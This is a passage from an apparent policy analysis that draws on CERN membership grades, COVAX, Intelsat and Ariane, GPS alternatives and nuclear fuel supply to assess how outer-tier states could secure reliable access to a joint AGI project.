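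India's payment for associate membership buys a voice in the Council, eligibility for posts, and the right to bid for contracts. Prestige probably matters too. Entry to the experiments does not require the payment, since China has three times as many users as India without paying for associate membership.

India would have to pay far more as a full member, which would give it one vote, the same as Estonia. Associates pay at least a tenth of a full share, so India's contribution could rise to as much as 189 million francs a year, slightly more than Britain pays.

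### States that have moved between grades

Small states can buy a vote for much less. Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025, after paying 70% of the full fee as an associate, according to STA's *Slovenia to become full member of CERN in second half of 2025*. Its full contribution for 2026 is 3.4 million francs, about 1 million a year more than it would pay as an associate. It also owed a one-off payment of 4.1 million francs. In return, it got a vote and better access to jobs and contracts. Estonia made the same move in 2024.

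Cyprus, by contrast, moved away from full membership. It applied in 2009 and became an associate on the way to membership in 2016. A CERN task force later found that Cyprus needed more physicists and more funding for them before full membership would benefit both sides. In 2024 Cyprus asked to become a regular associate instead, a status that has no time limit and costs less than full membership but comes without a vote. Given the task force's findings, it had little choice in the short term.

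Ireland became an associate in October 2025, and CERN now lists Chile as one too. Morocco and Egypt have shown interest in becoming the first African associates, according to Research Professional News' *Countries vie to become first African associate members*. States clearly see some value in the lower grades, but this doesn't prove that they are satisfied with having no vote. Many could not afford full membership or don't yet have enough physicists to qualify.

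### What exclusion did to Russia

Russia was an observer with a large presence in the experiments. *CERN International Relations Update* (Tsesmelis, 2024) reports that Russian institutes had 779 users at the end of 2023, more than those of all but four member states. CERN had suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Council then decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024.

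CERN's list of users for the end of 2024 has no entry for Russia. It includes 305 users from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow, with which CERN continued to cooperate. The 2023 list doesn't show this institute separately. If its users were part of the 779, about 470 Russian affiliations disappeared. Some of those physicists may have continued their work by moving to institutes abroad, so the number of people who left is probably lower.

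Russian institutes could not take back the detector parts they had built for the experiments. Other partners had to maintain those parts and find replacements for equipment that Russia was due to supply for later upgrades. The excluded physicists kept what they had learned and could still read CERN's published results, but losing their place in the collaborations ended their access to unpublished data and their part in the next round of construction.

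Russia's exclusion was much slower than the June 2026 cut-off, which took only hours. The Council announced its intention more than two years before Russia's agreement expired, which gave the experiments time to reassign work. A joint project could copy this notice period for political disputes, but it would probably still want the power to act faster if a model turned out to be dangerous.

CERN treated Ukraine very differently from Russia, waiving its contribution for 2025, and the members covered the 1 million francs between them. Governments would have stronger reasons to exclude a rival from an AGI project than from CERN, whose research gives neither country much military advantage.

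### Why a vote matters less at CERN

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* describes CERN's research as having a "pure scientific and fundamental character". It bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. A country can therefore use the discoveries even if it has paid nothing, and a member state that loses a vote on which particles to study next does not lose a service that its hospitals rely on.

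Physicists from states with lower grades of membership also gain skills they can use elsewhere. At the end of 2025, 3,283 doctoral students were working on the LHC experiments. A student who helps build a detector learns more than one who only reads the results, and she can take that knowledge home. Since the collaborations accept students from many non-member states, those states don't need a seat on the Council to benefit.

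A closed AGI project would offer neither of these benefits, and its output would have far more military and commercial value than a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. Core members would therefore have more reason to withhold results, and outsiders more reason to build their own AGI.

Even with good access and open results, some outsiders may want their own collider. China has studied building one much larger than the LHC. This doesn't prove that Chinese physicists are dissatisfied with CERN, because China has other motives, including prestige and training its own engineers.

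### Rules that an AGI project could borrow

CERN's cap on contracts and jobs would be easy to copy. For example, an outer-tier state could pay $50 million a year, and its firms and citizens could earn up to $50 million from the project, perhaps by supplying electricity, testing models or collecting text in local languages. The core would know it wasn't subsidising the state, but the state could still earn nothing. A guaranteed minimum of, say, $25 million would protect the state better, but would sometimes force the project to choose a worse supplier.

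Staff quotas would go beyond what CERN does. CERN rejects quotas, but it tries to include candidates from underrepresented states among the finalists and limits candidates from overrepresented members to half of those it invites. These softer rules may be starting to work, as the share of new staff from poorly balanced members rose from 21% in 2024 to 38% in 2025. But Germany's long-standing shortage of posts suggests that an outer-tier state should not rely on good intentions. Even large members have complained, and some have told CERN that their support for its next collider might depend on getting more posts.

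A quota at an AGI project would also have to specify which jobs it covers. A state would learn far more from ten fixed-term posts in the training team than from a hundred in the canteen, so the core members might offer only canteen jobs.

An AGI project could give outer-tier states more substantial work by dividing it up as CERN divides construction. Different institutes can build separate parts of a CERN detector and learn a great deal without controlling the whole machine. A group of outer-tier states could design the AGI project's safety tests, or build a medical model from start to finish. Training a frontier model is harder to divide, and these states would not learn how to do it by working on other parts of the project. But if they were later cut off, they would still have trained people and working tools, which is more than they would keep from API access alone.

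## COVAX and the move to vaccine manufacturing in Africa

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, was launched in April 2020. Within a year, it faced an emergency in which everyone wanted the output at once, a test that CERN's lower grades of membership have never had. A few countries had the vaccine factories, and many of the others relied on a promised share.

### How COVAX divided countries

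WHO, the UN's health agency, led COVAX together with CEPI, which funds vaccine research, and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi handled the purchasing. By the end of 2020, 190 economies had agreed to take part, according to Gavi (2023).

Richer participants paid for their own doses. They could either commit to a purchase or pay more upfront for the right to choose which vaccines they took, although Gavi expected the total cost to be the same either way. Ninety-two lower-income countries could receive free doses, for which donors gave more than $12 billion, according to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*. KEI, which campaigns for access to medicines, objected to the "stark difference in treatment" between the two groups.

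Gavi pooled the money and signed advance purchase agreements, in which it promised to buy a set number of doses if regulators approved a vaccine. With a large pool, Gavi could negotiate lower prices than most countries could alone. It could also back many vaccines at once in case some failed in trials.

Under WHO's rules, COVAX would then offer every country enough doses for 20% of its people before any country received more. A country of 50 million would get enough for 10 million people, or 20 million doses of a two-dose vaccine.

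For rich countries, COVAX was mainly insurance. *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 appraisal of pandemic financing, explains that the scheme gave them another source of vaccines if their own deals with manufacturers failed. In return, its designers expected them to help with deliveries in poorer countries and to be open about those deals.

COVAX owned no factories, had no power over export licences, and did little to spread vaccine production. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation commissioned by Gavi, found that an important design document mentioned technology transfer (teaching another manufacturer to make a vaccine) only once, in passing. To save time, Gavi's staff had chosen an approach in which donors and industry shaped the early design, while the countries that would depend on COVAX had little say.

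### Two billion doses for 2021

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021, including 950 million to the 92 lower-income countries. It made its first international delivery, to Ghana, on 24 February.

| Date | Total doses delivered |
|---|---|
| Early April 2021 | 38 million, to 100 countries |
| End of 2021 | Just under 1 billion, including 833 million for the lower-income countries |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
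| Early April 2022 | More than 1.4 billion |
| End of 2023 | Nearly 2 billion |

The figures for January and April 2022 come from Global Issues' *UN-backed COVAX mechanism delivers its 1 billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose* (2022) and PMLive.

The lower-income countries came fairly close to their own target, but most of their doses arrived in the last months of the year. In mid-January 2022, 36 of WHO's 194 members had still vaccinated less than 10% of their people.

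According to Gavi (2021), COVAX had deals on 6 June 2021 for 2.155 billion doses that year, slightly more than its target. By December it had delivered less than half of them. For the same reason, an outer-tier state should be wary of counting promised access as access it already has.

### Why the doses came late

Rich countries bought much of the early supply before COVAX could. By August 2020, the United States had funding deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses if the vaccines succeeded. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. COVAX had one purchase agreement at that point, with the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer.

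That agreement was sensible. The Serum Institute had a licence to make AstraZeneca's vaccine and charged COVAX only $3 a dose. Gavi ordered 200 million doses and paid half the price, $300 million, in advance, with help from the Gates Foundation. Both sides understood that the money would build extra capacity for the lower-income countries.

In April 2021, during a deadly second wave of COVID-19, the Indian government halted vaccine exports. COVAX had expected 64% of the doses in its first three allocation rounds to come from the Serum Institute of India. Gavi had paid for extra capacity, but the Indian government had residual control over the doses. Most of the institute's output that year went to people in India.

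Few governments would be likely to ship vaccines abroad in that situation. India's decision saved lives in India, which was itself one of the 92 countries that COVAX was meant to help, but it did not help clinics in countries such as Ghana. A promise to share output is least reliable when the supplier's own citizens need the same thing, which may also be when outsiders need it most.

Late funding is a more disputed cause. Gavi says it started without cash reserves, which limited the contracts it could sign early on. Cooper and colleagues found that some insiders agreed, but some senior ones said a lack of cash had never held up a finished deal. COVAX reached its agreements with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson months after it had substantial money. More cash in mid-2020 might have secured a better place in the queue, but it wouldn't have prevented India's export ban.

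Most of COVAX's contracts also had no enforceable delivery dates, so it could do little when a manufacturer was late. Stricter terms might have helped against a company that favoured other customers, but would have done little against a government that blocked vaccine exports. COVAX probably couldn't have got them anyway, since manufacturers already had more orders than they could fill.

Many people involved told the evaluators that manufacturers served richer customers first. No manufacturer has admitted this, and the evidence is not conclusive. Manufacturers did have a financial incentive to do so, because COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 a dose for Pfizer's vaccine, while rich countries paid an average of $20.85.

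COVAX's heavy reliance on one supplier made the export ban much more damaging, though it isn't clear that any other supplier could have provided as many doses in early 2021. COVAX signed six more agreements between May and July, but some of the new suppliers were slow or still waiting for approval. I think the rich countries' early purchases and the export ban mattered most of these causes, because fixing the others would have left COVAX competing for doses that governments had already claimed.

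### From shortage to surplus

Donations filled much of the gap and accounted for about half of COVAX's deliveries in 2021. The largest source was an American deal with Pfizer, which began at 500 million doses in June and later doubled. Other rich countries gave away doses they had ordered and no longer needed. Some of these were so close to expiry that recipients refused them.

By 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) reports that COVAX kept accepting donations, probably in part because of pressure from rich countries, while renegotiating its own contracts to reduce waste. Donors therefore had considerable influence over how many doses arrived and when.

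COVAX's defenders still have a good case. Poorer countries had typically waited years for new vaccines, but the first COVAX doses reached people in a lower-income country 39 days after vaccination began in rich ones. COVAX generally paid the lowest prices on the market. When COVAX closed in December 2023, it had supplied 74% of the COVID-19 vaccine doses that low-income countries received. Two-dose coverage had by then reached 57% in the 92 lower-income countries, compared with 67% worldwide.

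Gavi and its partners, which organised COVAX, estimate that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in those countries. Any such estimate depends on how many doses the countries would have found elsewhere. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, a modelling study, estimates that vaccines from all sources prevented 7.4 million deaths in 83 of the countries in the first year.

The same study estimates that another 156,900 people died because some countries missed the 20% target. These deaths equal about 2% of those that vaccines prevented, but more than half were in low-income countries, where meeting the target would have prevented 45% more deaths than vaccination actually did. Because the target was modest, the estimate leaves out further deaths that might have been prevented if poorer countries had received as many doses as rich ones.

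COVAX was very valuable to countries with no other supplier, even though it failed to guarantee timely access. An outer-tier state might reasonably accept a similar deal if it had no alternative. Countries with alternatives began pursuing them in 2021, which weakened COVAX's bargaining power.

### Buyers and know-how

African governments responded by trying to make more of their own vaccines. The African Union wants the continent to produce 60% of its vaccines by 2040. Africa needs more than a billion doses a year and makes only about 1% of them, as Imray (2026), in *South Africa's Biovac Aims to Dramatically Increase Vaccine Production*, reports. To go from 1% to 60% in 14 years, the share would have to grow by about 34% every year:

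(60 / 1)<sup>1/14</sup> ≈ 1.34.

Aspen, a South African drug company, had a large factory in Gqeberha and a licence to produce Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine under its own brand. But it suspended the programme in 2022 because it received too few orders, according to Business Day's *Aspen and Africa CDC in advanced talks to secure demand* (2026). COVAX had a surplus by then, and a local manufacturer can hardly compete with free imports.

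In May 2026 Aspen was discussing long-term purchase commitments with Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. The plan would set prices close to competitive market rates and could eventually cover hundreds of millions of doses a year. Neither side had signed anything binding. African governments would have to keep buying from local factories even when imports were cheaper, so their own budgets are part of the obstacle.

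Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, has been developing the know-how to make mRNA vaccines like Pfizer's and Moderna's. It is central to a programme that WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates drug licences, set up to spread the technology. Moderna didn't share its production methods, so Afrigen's scientists used published information to make a version of Moderna's vaccine in the laboratory by early 2022.

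In June 2026, South Africa's regulator certified Afrigen's facility to make products for early clinical trials, according to Afrigen (2026). The company took four years to reach this stage and still needs an approved vaccine to sell. WHO's director-general said the programme's next phase must focus on sustainability, including finding products and partners. Afrigen would keep the skills it now has even under an export ban, but it couldn't yet supply a country in a pandemic.

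Biovac, a company partly owned by the South African government, is closer to large-scale production. It is testing a cholera vaccine based on technology from the International Vaccine Institute in South Korea. If regulators approve the vaccine, it would be only the second made from start to finish in Africa, after a yellow fever vaccine from Senegal. Other African manufacturers often only put imported vaccine into vials, a step called "fill and finish".

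Biovac's new plant should open by the end of 2028. The company told Imray that the plant could produce around 150 million doses a year, including 30–40 million of the cholera vaccine. Burger (2026) reports in *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility* that the expansion will raise the company's total capacity to 500 million. The two figures may cover different facilities or stages of production. Even at 150 million doses, Biovac could supply up to 15% of Africa's needs, but only the cholera vaccine, which would cover 3–4% of those needs, would initially be made entirely in Africa.

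Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, funded partly with money left over from COVAX, is meant to help with demand by offering manufacturers payments linked to it. Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* reported in July 2026 that Gavi expected to make its first payments to an African manufacturer by the end of the year.

The accelerator has $1.2 billion to spend over ten years, or $120 million a year. That would be 80 cents a dose across Biovac's 150 million doses, a useful subsidy for a vaccine that sells for a few dollars. It would be only 20 cents a dose across the 600 million doses a year that the 2040 goal implies. The money could help a few factories get started, but it can't replace reliable government purchases.

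When the pandemic began, Brazil had experienced public institutes that could manufacture vaccines, and the state was a guaranteed customer. Brazil signed technology transfer agreements with AstraZeneca and Sinovac in June 2020, and the government invested about $350 million in the AstraZeneca agreement. Cooper and colleagues found that Brazil obtained 55% of its doses through the two agreements and only 3% from COVAX. Most African countries had neither experienced manufacturers nor a guaranteed customer, so Brazil's success doesn't show that they could have done the same in a year.

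The push for African production suggests that many governments were unhappy with access alone, but they haven't given up access. In 2023, 58 lower-income economies asked Gavi for 83 million COVID-19 doses for the following year. Local production is a way for them to depend less on imported vaccines, though they will still need imports for many years.

### Turning donations into a claim

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to give poorer countries a claim on vaccines before the next pandemic starts. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts to set aside part of their real-time production for WHO, with a target of 20%. They would donate at least half of this share and reserve the rest at affordable prices.

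"Real-time" is the important part because COVAX often received what was left after richer customers had taken their share. If a factory makes *K* doses and customers at home want *D*, then *K* − *D* are left for everyone else, so a small rise in demand at home can remove most of the supply abroad. In the table, the factory makes 100 doses.

| Doses wanted at home | Left for others without a claim | Set aside under a 20% claim |
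|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 92 | 8 | 20 |
| 110 | 0 | 20 |

If a manufacturer makes 100 doses and demand at home rises 15%, from 80 to 92, the doses left for other countries fall 60%, from 20 to 8. If other countries instead had a claim to a share of output, customers at home would have to wait for some of their doses, so the promise would be hard to keep. The WHO Pandemic Agreement gives WHO no authority to overrule national laws, so a government could still ban exports. The agreement also doesn't bind manufacturers that stay out of it, and the United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, has left WHO.

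Under the system for pathogen access and benefit sharing, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would owe benefits such as vaccines in return. This would give countries without factories some leverage, because manufacturers need the samples and sequences to develop vaccines.

Governments have not agreed on the annex that would set out this system. They missed their original deadline in May 2026 and extended the talks by up to a year. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

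Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that the main disputes in July were over whether users must sign enforceable contracts and whether they could download sequences anonymously. Richer countries want anonymous access. Their argument is reasonable, because researchers began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of the virus's sequence appearing online, and paperwork could slow such work. But it is hard to make a company pay for using a sequence if nobody knows who downloaded it.

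In September governments were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases to include. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the talks as slow but fairly friendly. After another round in November, governments again promised to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). So six years after COVAX began, the claim on production still isn't in force.

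### When computing capacity is the limit

A joint AGI project could copy the real-time share by reserving 20% of its servers' capacity for outer-tier states. The number of requests its chips can process would limit supply. Unlike a vaccine dose, which protects only one person, a chip can serve Kenya in the morning and Brazil in the afternoon. Demand also rises and falls during the day, so the core could often share spare capacity with little effect on its own users.

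But states can't stockpile this computing capacity. A late shipment of vaccine may still be useful, but a hospital can't recover an hour of computing it missed yesterday. As with shared supercomputers, timing matters as well as the total amount, so a treaty should guarantee capacity hour by hour.

Favouritism would also be harder to detect with AI than with vaccines. A government can count the vaccine shipments it receives, but an overloaded AI supplier could slow down its foreign users or send them to a weaker model without telling them. Cooper and colleagues couldn't establish whether manufacturers had put COVAX at the back of the queue, and recommended making access to those queues more transparent. For AI, outer-tier states could ask for independent records of response times and of which model answered each request.

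Local production is in one respect easier for AI models than for vaccines, because a country with enough chips and a few skilled engineers could have a copied model running within weeks, whereas a vaccine plant takes years to build and certify. The same chips could also run other models, so low demand for one model wouldn't leave the country with an idle factory, as Aspen's lack of orders did.

But a country that trained its own model would need customers as well as know-how, and its hospitals might prefer a better or cheaper American one. Governments that wanted a regional model as a fallback might have to commit to using it for some services before anyone built it, even though they would pay more for a weaker product in years when they still had access to foreign models.

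Reserved capacity wouldn't protect a state from every cut-off. India kept vaccines at home because it didn't have enough, but the American order of June 2026 was about security, and more servers would not have prevented it. More capacity makes it easier for a core tier to share a model with outsiders, but it doesn't make the core less afraid of how they might use it.

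## When users of foreign satellites, navigation signals and nuclear fuel built their own

Africa's vaccine plants are too new to show whether users who lose faith in a supplier end up better off building their own. Satellite communications, satellite navigation and nuclear fuel have much longer records. In each, a few states made what many others used, and some of the users later built a substitute. These cases can mislead because historians write far more about the states that built substitutes than about those that kept relying on foreign suppliers.

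### Intelsat's American majority

Intelsat began in 1964 with 19 countries. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each country ownership of the satellites and votes in proportion to what it had paid. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and Vatican City 0.05%. The founders estimated the cost at $200 million, so the American share came to $122 million and the Vatican's to $100,000.

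*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* gives the American share as 60.1%, but 61% fits the treaty better. Later members could dilute the founders' votes by at most 17%, which would leave the United States with

61% × 0.83 = 50.6%.

The United States' share of the votes started at 60.1% and could have fallen to just below half. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own votes, so the United States always needed some support to make them. The other founders had 39% between them and could decide nothing without the United States.

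The American company Comsat held the US share and managed the system. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join, and contracts went to the best bid. American companies were far ahead, so they won nearly all the early work. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reports that companies outside the United States got none of the spending on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third. Their share of the fourth was 28–37%.

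European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted weak terms in return for a promise to renegotiate, expecting a stronger bargaining position later. Their position did improve as European companies learned to build satellites. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped American votes at 40%, and Comsat lost its management role by 1979. An outer tier that had stopped developing AI could not expect the same improvement.

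### The conditions on launching Symphonie

In June 1967, France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites of their own, called Symphonie. According to the CIA memo, their motives included better technology, a larger share of Intelsat's contracts, and prestige. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. Some of the delay came from a rule that French and German companies must get equal amounts of work, which forced managers to keep reassigning tasks.

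The satellites also needed a rocket. A 1965 presidential directive barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellite systems. When Symphonie's directors asked NASA for launches in 1968, NASA offered to provide them for a fee if both sides agreed the project was experimental. The directors took this as a refusal to launch any satellite meant for regular service, and planned to use a European rocket, Europa II.

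The United States then proposed a bargain much like the one in tiered designs for AGI. It invited Europe to help pay for the next US space programme, including the Space Shuttle, and hoped that Europe would give up its own launcher. Secretary of State William Rogers described the main obstacle in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*. The Europeans wanted an assurance that the United States would launch their regional communications satellites if they gave up their launcher.

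The assurance weakened as the talks went on. In October 1970 the American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, promised to launch any satellite that Intelsat had not found against. Three months later, after complaints from Comsat, he adopted a stricter rule that required the satellite's sponsors to win two-thirds of Intelsat's Assembly. Intelsat had 77 members, so the Europeans would have needed the support of 26 countries to prevent an adverse finding under the original offer, but 52 to meet the new rule. Johnson wrote in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that he saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States objected, so in practice the guarantee depended on American approval of each satellite.

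Europa II failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. France and West Germany had to go back to NASA, which launched both Symphonie satellites from Florida, in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* says that the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. The restriction may have been slightly looser, since the two governments also agreed to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put the satellites into regular service. Either way, the United States did not refuse to launch Symphonie, contrary to the common story, but its conditions stopped the satellites from competing freely with Intelsat.

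### Ariane and its customers

In 1973, European governments agreed to develop another launcher, Ariane. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the agreement gave each large country a project it wanted: a rocket for France, a maritime satellite for Britain, and a leading part for West Germany in Spacelab, a laboratory carried by the Shuttle. The Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned* reports that France also promised to pay most of Ariane's cost.

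Ariane first flew in December 1979, more than six years after the decision and about 15 years after Europe's first joint launcher programme began. The cost was easier to accept because the United States had asked Europe to contribute at least $1 billion to the Shuttle, and the chief European negotiator thought a European launcher would cost about the same.

Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, crediting Symphonie with helping to bring about Ariane. He was well placed to know, but French officials and the European space industry both benefit from this account. France had wanted independence in space and in nuclear weapons well before NASA set its conditions. The CIA reported that, within months of seeking American help for an "experimental" project, French and German officials privately described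 it as the start of an operational system. NASA's conditions probably did more to persuade France's reluctant partners than to persuade France.

Britain faced the same conditions but cancelled its small rocket programme in 1971 because American launches were cheaper. The last rocket had already been built, and it put a satellite into orbit that October.

European governments had too few satellites to keep Ariane in production, according to a first-person account in Via Satellite, so the rocket needed foreign customers, much as African vaccine plants need guaranteed orders. Intelsat became an early customer, with its first order dated to 1977 in the same account, even though Europe had built Ariane partly because of Intelsat's rules. By the early 1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch business.

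Many states reduced their dependence on Intelsat without building rockets. They could buy a launch and then control the satellite. In the mid-1990s, the OECD counted domestic satellite systems in 13 of its member countries, and Eutelsat, a European system, served 44 countries.

This competition also helped countries that had not built their own systems. It forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, and a rule against price discrimination meant that poorer countries paid less too. Rich countries then had less reason to support the organisation, which became a private company in 2001. ITSO, the treaty body that remained to protect public access, has 149 member states (ITSO 2026). It now oversees the obligations of SES, which bought Intelsat in July 2025.

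### GPS and three stories of denial

The Global Positioning System (GPS) gives users no vote and charges them nothing. The US military runs the satellites, which broadcast their positions and the time to anyone with a receiver. The receiver works out its distance from each satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. If its own clock is wrong by *b* seconds, every measured distance is wrong by the same amount:

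measured distance = true distance + *cb*,

where *c* is the speed of light. The receiver has to find three coordinates and *b*, so it needs signals from four satellites. An error of a third of a microsecond in one satellite's time puts its measured distance out by about 100 metres.

The United States used this sensitivity to keep the best accuracy for its armed forces. Until May 2000 it disturbed the timing of the civilian signal, so users could be about 100 metres from where their receivers showed them, while the military had an accurate, encrypted signal. Civilians found they could partly correct the error by using a receiver at a known location to measure it and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service while the Defense Department was still degrading the signal.

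President Clinton ended the practice, but users everywhere had learned from it that the supplier could make the service worse whenever it chose. Governments and newspapers also tell more dramatic stories about GPS that have much less evidence behind them.

| Story | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The United States degraded the civilian signal until 2000 | The US government announced the policy and its end | Nothing important |
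| China lost track of missiles near Taiwan in 1996 because the United States cut off GPS | A retired Chinese officer told a newspaper so in 2009 | American confirmation, or published technical data |
| The United States refused India GPS data in the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan | Indian press reports and later statements by officials | A published request or refusal |

It is also unclear what the United States could have withheld in the Indian story. Indian soldiers with ordinary receivers already had the degraded signal, so a request would make most sense for the encrypted one. Neither story explains very well why a national system was started. China approved BeiDou in 1994, two years before the missile launches, and India approved its regional system in 2006, seven years after the war. Even so, officials who believed the stories may have found it easier to argue for funding.

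Europe gave its reasons for Galileo more openly. In 1999 the European Commission argued that Europe should not depend on a system controlled by a foreign military, and that European companies should have a share of a growing market. Ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, even though the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal almost two years earlier and the Pentagon had lobbied NATO governments against the project.

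Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years later than planned. The EU set aside about €7 billion for it and a smaller navigation service between 2014 and 2020 alone. When Galileo's service failed for almost a week in July 2019, most users hardly noticed, because their receivers also used GPS.

Galileo also had partners with limited access. China pledged €200 million to the project in 2003, but Europe kept it out of the security-sensitive work. China later completed its own system, BeiDou, which began regional service in 2012 and covered the world by 2020. Britain lost its place in Galileo's secure work when it left the EU, even though British engineers had helped build the satellites. It studied a national system, estimated to cost £3–5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. It could still use Galileo's open signals, and its closest ally, the United States, ran GPS.

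India's system was much cheaper, but a government that builds a substitute also has to keep paying to maintain it. India approved about 14 billion rupees in 2006 (roughly $300 million at the time) and had seven satellites in orbit by 2016. Several of their atomic clocks then failed, and by mid-2025 only four satellites were providing a navigation service, the minimum for finding a position.

### Eurodif, Urenco and sealed machines

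About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that most reactors use as fuel. Enrichment raises this to 3–5% for an ordinary power reactor, and the same centrifuges can raise it to the roughly 90% typical of a bomb. Enrichment suppliers therefore have a security reason to share the fuel but not the centrifuges.

The United States was almost the only Western supplier of nuclear fuel until the 1970s. In 1974 it stopped accepting new orders because it had committed all its capacity, which worried its customers in Europe and Japan. A 1963 agreement promised American fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for 30 years, but after India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress passed a law with stricter conditions for exports. In this well-documented case, the United States stopped supplying Tarapur despite its written guarantee, and France took over in the early 1980s.

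Iran's experience with Eurodif is more ambiguous. France built this enrichment plant with several European partners. In 1975 Iran bought 40% of a holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif, which gave it

40% × 25% = 10%

of the plant and a claim on a tenth of the output. It also lent $1 billion for construction. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its reactor orders and stopped its payments. When it later asked for uranium, France refused to deliver any. France repaid the loan with interest in a settlement of 1991, and Iran kept its shares, but it never received any fuel.

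Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that a country must enrich its own uranium. Eurodif did not deliver fuel to Iran, but Iran had broken off the arrangement first and had no working power reactor to fuel. Spain and Belgium each held about 11% of Eurodif and received fuel for decades, so owning a share without getting the technology could work well for a country on good terms with France. Iran secretly bought centrifuge designs in 1987. Its one nuclear power station, which opened in 2011, runs on Russian fuel, so fuel supply alone does not explain its enrichment programme.

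Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had reacted to American dominance by founding Urenco in 1970. They developed centrifuges together and guarded the designs closely. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Urenco's machines now enrich uranium in the United States and France under "black box" arrangements. Local staff run the plant, but only the specialist supplier may see how the centrifuges work. Both countries have nuclear weapons, yet they accepted this. Each has the plant on its own soil, so a supplier can't switch it off from abroad, and each can stockpile the enriched uranium. The American government accepts sealed machines for electricity but still pays to develop a domestic centrifuge for defence, because Urenco's treaties limit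 its technology to peaceful use.

### A fuel bank that nobody has used

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. Donors, including the American investor Warren Buffett, gave $150 million for it. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. To buy from it, a country must pay the market price and be in good standing with the IAEA's inspectors, so a state in a dispute like Iran's could not have used it.

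No country has used the bank. Commercial supply has been reliable enough for most, so the guarantee remains untested.

Earlier proposals had asked countries to give up enrichment in exchange for assured fuel. Several refused, including some with no immediate plans to enrich. They argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and that such a deal would permanently divide the world into makers and buyers. South Africa mines uranium and might one day earn more by selling it enriched. Brazil and Argentina already had enrichment programmes. The final version of the bank does not require countries to give up enrichment, but those three were among the six that abstained in the board's vote.

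The United Arab Emirates did promise not to enrich uranium, in a 2009 agreement with the United States. It now has four large reactors and buys fuel from several suppliers. It also negotiated the right to ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal. An outer-tier state could ask for the same clause, and the core would give up nothing by agreeing as long as it treats everyone alike.

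### Counting the states that never built

The table compares users that built their own systems with users that did not. ITSO membership is only a rough guide to satellite use, because joining is free.

| Technology | States compared | With their own | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching satellites | 149 ITSO members | About 12, or about 30 if Ariane counts for all its European partners | 120 to 137 |
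| Satellite navigation | 193 UN members | 32, including 27 through the EU | 161 |
| Uranium enrichment | 31 states with power reactors at the end of 2025 | 12 | 19 |

The enrichment row overstates how often buyers turned into makers. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, five of the 12 states that enrich uranium, first did so for weapons. That leaves seven: the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Argentina, India, Pakistan and Iran. The other column includes Canada and Romania, whose reactors run on natural uranium. Without them, 17 states run reactors that need enriched fuel and buy all of it.

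Hardly any country relies on GPS alone, because ordinary phones combine signals from several systems. The 161 states without navigation satellites of their own got this protection against losing GPS for free, since an extra user adds nothing to the cost of broadcasting. In AI, each request to a hosted model costs the supplier money, so the nearest equivalent is an open-weight model, which others can run themselves.

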